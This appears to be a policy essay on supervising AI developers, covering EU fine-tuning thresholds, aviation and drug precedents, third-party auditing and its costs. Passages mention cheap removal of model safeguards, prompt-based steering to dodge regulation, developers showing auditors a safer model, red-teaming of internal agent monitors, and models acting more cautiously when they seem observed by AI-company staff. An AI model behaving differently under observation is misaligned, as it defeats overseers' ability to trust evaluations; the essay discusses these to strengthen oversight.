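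Whether to use a compute threshold that misses some dangerous models depends on how much it saves in testing and how much harm the missed models do. Suppose there are 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $59,000, the average cost of an FDA inspection. Testing them all would cost $59 million. If the threshold picks out 50 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, testing costs about $3 million. The supervisor saves $56 million and misses two dangerous models, so the threshold is worth using only if each missed model does less than about $28 million of harm on average. The example is invented, but it suggests that compute alone is a poor basis for deciding which models to test for catastrophic risks. A supervisor could cheaply catch some of the missed models by also testing a random sample of those below the threshold and any that perform surprisingly well on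 public benchmarks.

### Tiers based on ability or use

Heim and Koessler accept that tested ability is a better guide to risk than training compute, but ability is harder to measure and cannot be tested until the model exists. The result also depends on how much compute the tester uses. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute to answer questions can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. A test that uses too little compute could therefore put a model in too low a tier. Developers also have a reason to make their models look less capable, just as charter operators have a reason to call their flights private, so the supervisor would need to run or check the tests itself.

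| Basis for the tier | When a supervisor can use it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small models with strong abilities |
| Tested ability | After training, and again after each major change | Abilities that testers don't look for or can't bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Private copies of open-weight models |
| Use | When a product is on sale or in service | Misuse of a model that anyone can download |

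As with exemptions, ability is the most useful basis for setting duties on open-weight models. Compute can help a supervisor choose which upstream models to test first, but it is almost no help in assessing a fine-tuner. For deployers, use is a better basis, because the same model could draft adverts or suggest drug doses, and only the product that suggests doses needs much attention.

The six-person company that sells a writing assistant to forty clinics would be in the lowest tier by revenue, by its own training compute and by number of customers. Tiers based on use would place it higher if the assistant's notes influence which drugs patients receive. The company would probably have to classify itself at first, and it would have an incentive to call the product a typing aid. The supervisor could compare that label with the company's advertising, but it would also need to ask the clinics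 whether doctors rely on the notes for drug warnings.

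## Rules for those who modify someone else's product

The six-person company changed a model that someone else had trained and tested, so it is not obvious which of the two should be responsible for the missing drug warnings. Aviation and drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies routinely alter aircraft they did not design and copy drugs they did not invent. Those regulators mainly consider how a change could affect safety, whereas the EU's rule for AI models depends mainly on how much computing power the change took, which is a much worse guide.

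### New wingtips on an old jet

US and European regulators let companies make minor changes to an approved aircraft with little oversight. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or the way the aircraft operates. An outside company needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change. As Williams and colleagues explain, this certificate approves both the new part and its effect on the original design. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to check nearly the whole aircraft again, the company needs a new type certificate, as if it had designed a new aircraft.

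Tamarack Aerospace, a small company in Idaho, designed winglets for Cessna's CitationJet business jets. Winglets are upturned wingtips that save fuel but put extra load on the wing, so owners would normally have to strengthen it. Tamarack instead added small movable panels that reduce the load in gusts. Its British partner, Cranfield Aerospace, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate.

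The FAA first had to decide which safety rules applied. Its rules for small aircraft did not cover a system whose failure could overload the wing, so it wrote special conditions for this one. The applicant had to show that the wing would be strong enough both with the panels working and after they failed. Applicants prove this with calculations, ground tests and test flights, and the FAA checks that the test aircraft matches the drawings. European regulators approved the winglets in 2015 and the FAA followed in 2016. The certificate covers only the design, so whoever installs the winglets on a jet must also check that they are compatible with any earlier modifications, and record the work.

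The certificate holder remains accountable after approval and must report failures to the FAA. In November 2018, a jet with Tamarack's winglets crashed in Indiana, killing three people. Investigators initially blamed the system's panels, a finding Tamarack disputed. In 2019, regulators grounded the roughly 90 jets that had the system until owners installed a fix, while unmodified CitationJets kept flying. Regulators could single out the modified jets because every jet has a record of its modifications. A supervisor trying to find every model derived from a faulty AI model would have to rely on tags that uploaders can leave out.

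### Copied and altered drugs

The maker of a generic drug does not have to repeat the original manufacturer's clinical trials. It must show that its product has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength, and usually that the body absorbs it in the same way. Researchers typically give both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers, then measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and its peak concentration there. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original must normally lie entirely between 80% and 125%, so a generic with an average ratio of 95% would fail if the interval ran from 78% to 116%.

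The copier bears the burden of proof, so a study that is too small counts against the copier. Williams and colleagues suggest similarly that anyone who modifies an AI model show that it meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. Suppose the original model complies with 2% of harmful requests. If a fine-tuner tries 100 such requests and the new model complies with two, the fine-tuner has shown only that the true rate is probably below about 7%. If the model complies with 200 out of 10,000, the rate is probably below 2.3%.

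Even this method can fail if the regulator accepts evidence about the wrong product. In 2006 the FDA approved a 300 mg generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL based on tests of the 150 mg version. Patients complained that it didn't work as well. The FDA eventually ran its own study, found the two drugs were not equivalent, and had the generic withdrawn in 2012. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a fine-tuning method on a small model and assuming the results hold for a larger one.

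European regulators also control changes that a company makes to its own approved drug. They call these changes "variations" and sort them by risk:

- For the most trivial changes, such as dropping one of several factories, the company can go ahead and notify the regulator within a year.
- For other minor changes, such as a longer shelf life backed by test data, the company notifies the regulator first and waits 30 days for objections.
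- For major changes, such as using the drug to treat another disease, the company needs approval in advance.

A change not on the official lists normally goes into the middle group, though the regulator can move it up. This default is sensible because the regulator hears about an unfamiliar change before any patient takes the altered drug. Some changes, such as a new strength or a switch from tablets to injections, go beyond a variation and need an assessment much like the one for a new drug.

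This system works because the company already has a licence it could lose. Outsiders generally need their own approval before selling an altered drug, with exceptions such as compounding pharmacies. Most fine-tuners have no licence and have never dealt with a regulator.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", usually the organisation that developed it, but does not specify when someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat this as likely if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

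The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D units of compute, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Fine-tuning the whole model on d tokens takes about 6 × N × d. The ratio is d/D, so the rule depends on whether the modifier used a third as much data as the original developer. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. A company that fine-tuned the model on 50 million tokens of consultation notes would have used 1/300,000 of the original amount.

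For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A fine-tune that uses 10^21 FLOP needs about 3,300 times less compute than that. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, this fine-tune costs about $1,700, while reaching the threshold would cost almost $6 million. Removing safeguards can cost far less than either. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200.

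Modifiers who don't know how much compute the original developer used, and can't estimate it, substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The substitute limit is usually stricter, because it is calculated as if the original model had only just reached its tier. If training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^24, or 50 times the substitute limit. Modifiers therefore have reason to ask upstream developers for the figure.

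A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The copyright policy and the public summary of training data cover only the data that the modifier added. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The guidelines then presume that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full safety duties of the upper tier. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

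The Commission does not appear to have changed the rule since. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) still gives one-third as the threshold for firms that build agents on other companies' models, and *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists the 10^25 FLOP threshold as still in force. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the latter to 10^26, which would also raise the substitute limit for systemic-risk models tenfold. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

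### Changes that slip under the line

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. A threshold this high suits the documentation duty, since few people need a new document for every small adjustment, but it is a bad fit for the safety duties. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning to remove a systemic-risk model's safeguards has no duty to test the result or tell anyone about it.

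The Commission might be able to act anyway. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, notes that the core test is "significant change" and that one-third is only a rule of thumb. Officials could argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute the removal took. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and gives crossing the one-third threshold as that circumstance. A fine-tuner who relied on this would have a decent defence. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

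Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also do not specify whether one firm's successive changes add up. The gap could be larger when several firms modify a model in turn. If four firms each add 30% of the original compute, the final model has used more than twice the original's training compute, yet no firm has crossed the threshold when measured against the original. The rule does not cover the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original developer adds later counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so its existing duties continue.

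Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* reports that an earlier draft of the guidelines also made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original compute and the modification together crossed 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final guidelines' section on modifiers has no such provision, which leaves a gap. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier added 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the modifier would have had the full safety duties under the draft. Under the final one-third rule, the modifier has none of these duties, because 2 × 10^24 is only 22% of the original compute.

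A developer can also change a model without using any training compute, by giving it new standing instructions, connecting it to a collection of documents or writing software that lets it act as an agent. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission has never clearly defined "AI model", so it is unclear whether some modified models are regulated. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a firm could steer a high-risk AI system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it has not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

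### Measuring the change itself

A supervisor could instead compare how the model behaves before and after the modification. The Commission's research centre published a study of how to do this by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. Their preferred method scores both models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

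d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o is the original model's score in each area and a is the altered model's. If the original scores 5, 4, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning raises the third score to 5, the distance is 2. If a fine-tuner only removes the safeguards, the model may still score 5, 4, 3 and 4, in which case the distance is zero. The method would therefore pass a model that now helps people make weapons, even though it would flag one that had become better at algebra. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities don't, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work.

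They also consider comparing the two models' answers to individual questions, using a score that corrects for agreement by chance:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models agree 90% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, the score is 0.75. A supervisor could choose questions about a particular danger, which makes this method more useful for finding removed safeguards, but the standard version works only for multiple-choice questions, and harmful requests rarely take that form. A simpler check would be to send both models the same harmful requests and count how many each refuses.

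Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say how much a model must change to count as new, because they consider that a policy choice. They accept that compute, cost or the amount of data could replace direct measurement, but only after experiments have shown that these predict how much a model's behaviour changes. They also note that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, which suggests that no single compute threshold can work for every kind of change.

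### Four ways to pick out risky modifiers

Williams and colleagues list fifteen possible criteria for deciding which modifiers to regulate. They want a criterion that is a good guide to risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not so broad that it covers everyone, but none of the fifteen meets all these conditions. The table compares the four criteria most relevant to fine-tuners.

| Criterion | Example of a rule | What it misses | Who could check it |
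|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The modification used more than a set share of the original compute | Cheap removal of safeguards; training runs that stop just below the line | A cloud provider if the modifier rented chips; otherwise an examiner with access to the modifier's records |
| Data | The fine-tuning data exceeded a set amount, or covered biological weapons | Small but harmful datasets; dangerous material that looks like ordinary biology | An examiner who can demand the dataset |
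| Type of change | The modifier altered the safety features | Accidental damage to safeguards; new techniques that the rule does not list | Anyone who can test both versions |
| Measured ability | The modified model does much better on dangerous tasks | Removed safeguards, unless the tests cover refusals; abilities that testers fail to bring out | The supervisor or an independent tester, but only once the model exists |

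Existing compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, even though compute looks like the easiest of these to measure. For a published model, outsiders can more easily check the type of change and the model's measured ability, because anyone can download the original and modified versions and compare them.

### Combining compute with judgment

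Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tune as a substantial modification until tests show otherwise, which is close to how drug regulators treat a generic. They rejected this as too burdensome for small firms. The rule would also overwhelm a supervisor. People add about 200 derivatives of Qwen to Hugging Face every day, which would mean some 70,000 sets of test results a year for that family of models alone.

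"Supervising Thousands of AI Developers" favours keeping the one-third compute rule and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if the modification crossed the compute threshold or the review found major risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The main reason given for the review is that even a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes in unexpected and harmful ways. But a review done before testing can't reliably find a problem that nobody expects, and a firm that wants to avoid a provider's duties would be deciding for itself whether they apply.

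Williams and colleagues propose a more specific test, which a supervisor would apply in this order:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly alter the safeguards in a significant way? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk? If so, the duties also apply.

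Such reasons include a warning from the upstream developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, and a large amount of compute. "Supervising Thousands of AI Developers" suggests that the compute line might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model, which would be 10^24 FLOP under the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

A modifier that meets the test would have to register with the authorities, stating which model it modified, how, and what it plans to do with the result. It would also have to show either that the modification does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has taken measures to deal with the risk, such as adding safeguards or restricting where the model can run. If the upstream developer has made a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a given setting, the modifier could show that this argument still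 holds. A company that modifies an aircraft similarly relies on the original type certificate for the parts its change does not affect.

This is clearly better than the one-third rule because it covers anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from a regulated model, even if doing so cost only $200. Williams and colleagues would exempt cases where the upstream developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. That seems right, since otherwise people would have to register harmless experiments.

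The "reason to believe" test would probably not cover the company with the forty clinics, however, because it did not know that fine-tuning had made its model less cautious and nobody had warned it. A firm that never tests its model is less likely to have a reason to believe that something is wrong, which gives firms a slight incentive not to test. The FAA avoids this problem by requiring evidence for every major change, whether or not the applicant suspects a fault. An AI supervisor could require a standard safety test, much of it automated, before anyone sells or publishes a modified version of a regulated model.

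The test also leaves out anyone who starts from an unregulated model. Williams and colleagues concede that a less advanced model could become dangerous if someone improved it enough, but they want to reinforce existing rules on upstream developers rather than extend regulation to more models. Someone who publishes a stripped model anonymously is unlikely to register. A duty to register would still help, because officials could act against that person for failing to register without proving that the model had hurt anybody.

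They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers, and regulating modifiers only if modified models still cause enough harm. But such harm is hard to trace while nobody keeps track of who modified what. Registration would start to fill that gap and is cheap compared with testing, so there is a good case for introducing it first.

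## Third-party auditors and who pays them

A supervisor could use a register to find out who has modified a model, but not whether the modified model is safe. That takes testing, and 100 government examiners cannot test thousands of models. Many regulators deal with this kind of shortage by making firms hire private examiners, known as third-party auditors, and relying on the auditors' reports. The industry pays for the work, so the number of auditors can grow with the number of firms without the legislature funding more officials.

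Third-party auditing starts with a written standard that firms must meet. An accreditation body decides which auditors are competent to test firms against it. An accredited auditor examines the firm and writes a report. The regulator acts on the report, for instance by keeping a product off the market until the auditor is satisfied, or by sending its own examiners to the firms with the worst results.

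Third-party auditing lets a supervisor watch a smaller number of audit firms instead of every developer. If 5,000 AI developers each needed a yearly audit and each audit firm had 50 clients, there would be 100 audit firms. A staff of 100 examiners that could examine only 400 developers a year, or 8%, could examine every audit firm four times a year.

An audited firm usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so strict or thorough auditors lose clients to more lenient or cheaper ones. Auditors also have reputations to protect, so it isn't obvious in advance how much this conflict of interest distorts their reports.

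### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the board.

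The safeguards were good on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

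The researchers drew lots among 633 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 473 plants, most of them textile factories, with 240 in the old system and 233 in a reformed one. The reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
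- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

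Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the re-checks found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-check readings. Auditors were apparently inventing readings that met the limit but were not low enough to seem too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in their reports falsely showed compliance.

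The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, and 39% of the particle readings under the reform still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the board, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty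 plants in the old system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Audit reports gave plants a reason to clean up because the board had a record of harsh penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An AI supervisor that collected honest reports but did not act on them could not expect the same result.

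Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but they have some evidence on two parts. Reported pollution jumped just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants in the old system. The experiment covers only one kind of audit in one Indian state, but research they cite on credit ratings also suggests that who pays can affect the results. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

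### Why a few re-checks go a long way

Each plant had a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, but an auditor with many plants was much more likely to have at least one re-checked. If a team invented the readings at all 15 of its plants, the chance that none would be re-checked was 0.8^15, or about 3.5%.

If a supervisor can visit only 8% of firms a year, a developer who breaks the rules has a 92% chance of escaping a visit. If the supervisor uses the same visits to re-check audits instead, an auditor who fakes the reports of all 50 clients has less than a 2% chance (0.92^50) of escaping a re-check. An auditor who is lenient with just one client still has a 92% chance of escaping a re-check of that audit, so re-checks are much better at catching auditors who never do the work than those who are occasionally lenient.

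### Madoff's accountant and the PIP implants

When Bernard Madoff's investment business collapsed in December 2008, its clients' statements showed almost $65 billion, most of which did not exist. Its auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, a firm with one active accountant in a small office outside New York City. That accountant, David Friehling, approved the accounts for years with almost no checking, while Madoff's business paid his firm up to $14,500 a month. According to the SEC, Friehling and his family also had millions of dollars invested with Madoff. Friehling pleaded guilty in 2009, though he said he had not known about the fraud.

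A competent auditor would have asked an outside party to confirm that the shares existed. Friehling did not, and nobody found out because he had told the accountants' professional association that he did no audits, so it did not have other accountants regularly review his work. A federal body already inspected the auditors of listed companies, but not those of privately owned brokers like Madoff's. The SEC had looked into Madoff several times and missed the fraud, so replacing private auditors with officials would not necessarily have helped.

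The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is more troubling because its auditor did visit the company. A European manufacturer of high-risk medical devices can't sell them until a private certifier, called a notified body, has approved the design and the quality system. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large and respected German company, to certify its breast implants.

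PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. The inspectors did not test any implants or check the purchasing records, which would probably have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, at least 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

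In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies, the auditors that certify medical devices, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nonetheless held TÜV Rheinland, which had audited the breast implant maker PIP, liable in 2021. TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it too. The court and the company may both be right, since an auditor can follow a weak standard carefully and still miss a fraud. The EU now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

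An AI developer could copy PIP's deception more easily than a factory could, by giving the auditor a safer version of its model than the one it sells to customers. An auditor who reads only the documents, or tests only the model file the developer provides, would not notice the difference.

### Inspecting the auditors

The United States began inspecting the auditors of listed companies after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers, inspects and fines auditors under the SEC's oversight.

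Each year the PCAOB inspects every audit firm with more than 100 listed clients. It inspects firms with 100 or fewer at least once every three years. Only about a dozen US firms are large enough to be inspected yearly. The inspectors pick some of a firm's recent audits, mostly the riskiest plus a few at random, read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work. The PCAOB publishes the failings they find in individual audits, but keeps criticism of the firm's overall quality control confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

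In 2024, inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the figure was 20%. These percentages overstate the problem somewhat because inspectors look for risky audits. Even so, smaller audit firms have more failings but get fewer inspections, which is a problem if small AI developers hire small auditors.

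BF Borgers, a little-known Colorado firm at the cheap end of the audit market, built up hundreds of listed clients, many of them small companies. In May 2024, the SEC barred it from auditing listed companies after finding that its staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new audits. The SEC said more than 1,500 filings were affected. All the firm's clients then had to find another auditor quickly.

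Inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors were in countries that barred PCAOB inspectors. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused access may differ in other ways, but the result fits the findings from Gujarat.

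Congress still lets companies pay their own auditors, though directors outside management now choose the auditor and the law limits what else the auditor can sell to the company. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The PCAOB's own funding is closer to the Gujarat model, since it comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, none of which can cut off the money because it dislikes an inspection.

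### When certifiers run short

After the PIP scandal, the EU adopted much stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and made every notified body apply for approval again. About 80 notified bodies existed in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had won approval under the new rules when they took effect in May 2021.

By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules but had received only 1,990 certificates. An application typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 21,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024. Even if notified bodies had issued all 1,990 new certificates in the 17 months since the rules took effect, replacing the old ones at that pace would have taken about 15 years.

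Many manufacturers planned to stop selling some products in Europe, and doctors worried about losing devices for rare conditions, which may have only one supplier. In March 2023, the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 to comply for higher-risk devices and until the end of 2028 for others. So for several years the stricter system was largely not in use, and many devices stayed on the market under old certificates. The number of notified bodies has grown to about 50 since 2023.

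The EU raised the standard for medical device auditors and increased the work for each audit at the same time. Each change was reasonable after the PIP breast implant scandal, but a new certifier takes years to build up. Nobody has yet had to find auditors for thousands of AI developers, and fewer people can do that work than could audit medical devices.

### Outside auditors at the largest AI companies

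On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees all three.

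*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start before they have a standard to check against, and each company will write its own standard. The accord originally had no dates, and the companies still have not agreed when the auditors must finish. It creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

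The accord also doesn't define who can be an auditor or what makes one independent. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, that two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from such rules, but she is right about the gap. The independent reviews are probably the most valuable of her proposals, because Gujarat already had qualifications and licences and nearly a third of readings there were still false.

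The Illinois audit requirement will at least be legally binding when it takes effect in 2028. For California, Ziosi recommends a stronger system for evaluating models.

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as checking a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole organisation, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally.

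*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 roughly matches today's practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", meaning reliable enough for countries that do not trust each other. The paper recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI, and Level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. The levels help readers judge how much confidence to place in a report, because a clean result after limited testing means much less than one after months inside the company.

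AVERI designed this for leading companies. Its own small size suggests that the field is young. At launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff.

### What the auditors can see

In the summer of 2026, two outside researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. One worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the unusually deep access they had. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

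Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters more than access to documents, because an auditor with a million files can't get anything done. But he worries that auditors who work in a company's offices will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling such arrangements "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Public officials can have much the same problem, as the FAA's supervisor at Southwest Airlines did.

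An audit can also give misleading results if a model responds differently to auditors than to ordinary customers. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. On average, the models were slightly more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies, so an auditor should sometimes test a model while posing as an ordinary customer.

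METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, which avoids the usual conflict over fees, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Access is valuable to an evaluator, and a company can withdraw it. METR acknowledges that its earlier agreements sometimes let companies approve reports before publication. The pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) removed this right for the joint report, but METR says the pilot was still "not designed to provide robust accountability".

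More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders have signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, that payment not depend on the findings, and that evaluators control what they publish. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as another evaluator appears to conflict with the condition on other business, since the two companies have had a large commercial partnership since 2025.

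These conditions would prevent the crudest abuses, but a company could still choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. Auditors in Gujarat knew that a bad report could lose them the client, even without a fee that depended on the findings. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. For now, much depends on the character of a few non-profits that donors support and companies are willing to admit, which could work for six companies but not for thousands.

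### The cost of auditing 5,000 developers

The exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, one METR staff member spent three weeks on part of the company's monitoring and security systems. Neither was an audit of a whole company, so a full audit of a frontier AI developer would take longer.

At six person-weeks each, auditing 5,000 developers once a year would take 30,000 person-weeks. If each auditor works 46 weeks a year, that would require about 650 auditors. The table also shows a hypothetical two-day check. The table uses a cost of $300,000 a year per auditor, including overheads, which may be low for people whom AI companies also want to hire.

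| Type of check | Person-weeks per developer | Auditors for 5,000 developers | Auditors for 15,000 developers | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at OpenAI (Rein and Kaufman) | 6 | About 650 | About 1,960 | $39,000 |
| As at Anthropic (METR) | 3 | About 330 | About 980 | $20,000 |
| Two-day standard check | 0.4 | About 43 | About 130 | $2,600 |

The total for 5,000 developers would be about $196 million a year at the OpenAI rate and $13 million for the two-day check. The money could be found, since the SEC spends more than twice the larger sum on examinations. Finding 650 people who can examine a frontier developer's systems in depth is much harder. But most small developers don't have systems like OpenAI's, and a company of six people would have to put every employee through two interviews to provide a dozen.

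In two days, an auditor could confirm which model the company had started from, run a standard set of automated tests on the original and fine-tuned versions, read the company's own test results and talk to one or two people. That would catch most fine-tuners who had removed a model's safeguards or done no testing. The auditor would have no time to read code, design tests for the particular product, or try to get round the safeguards as a determined attacker would.

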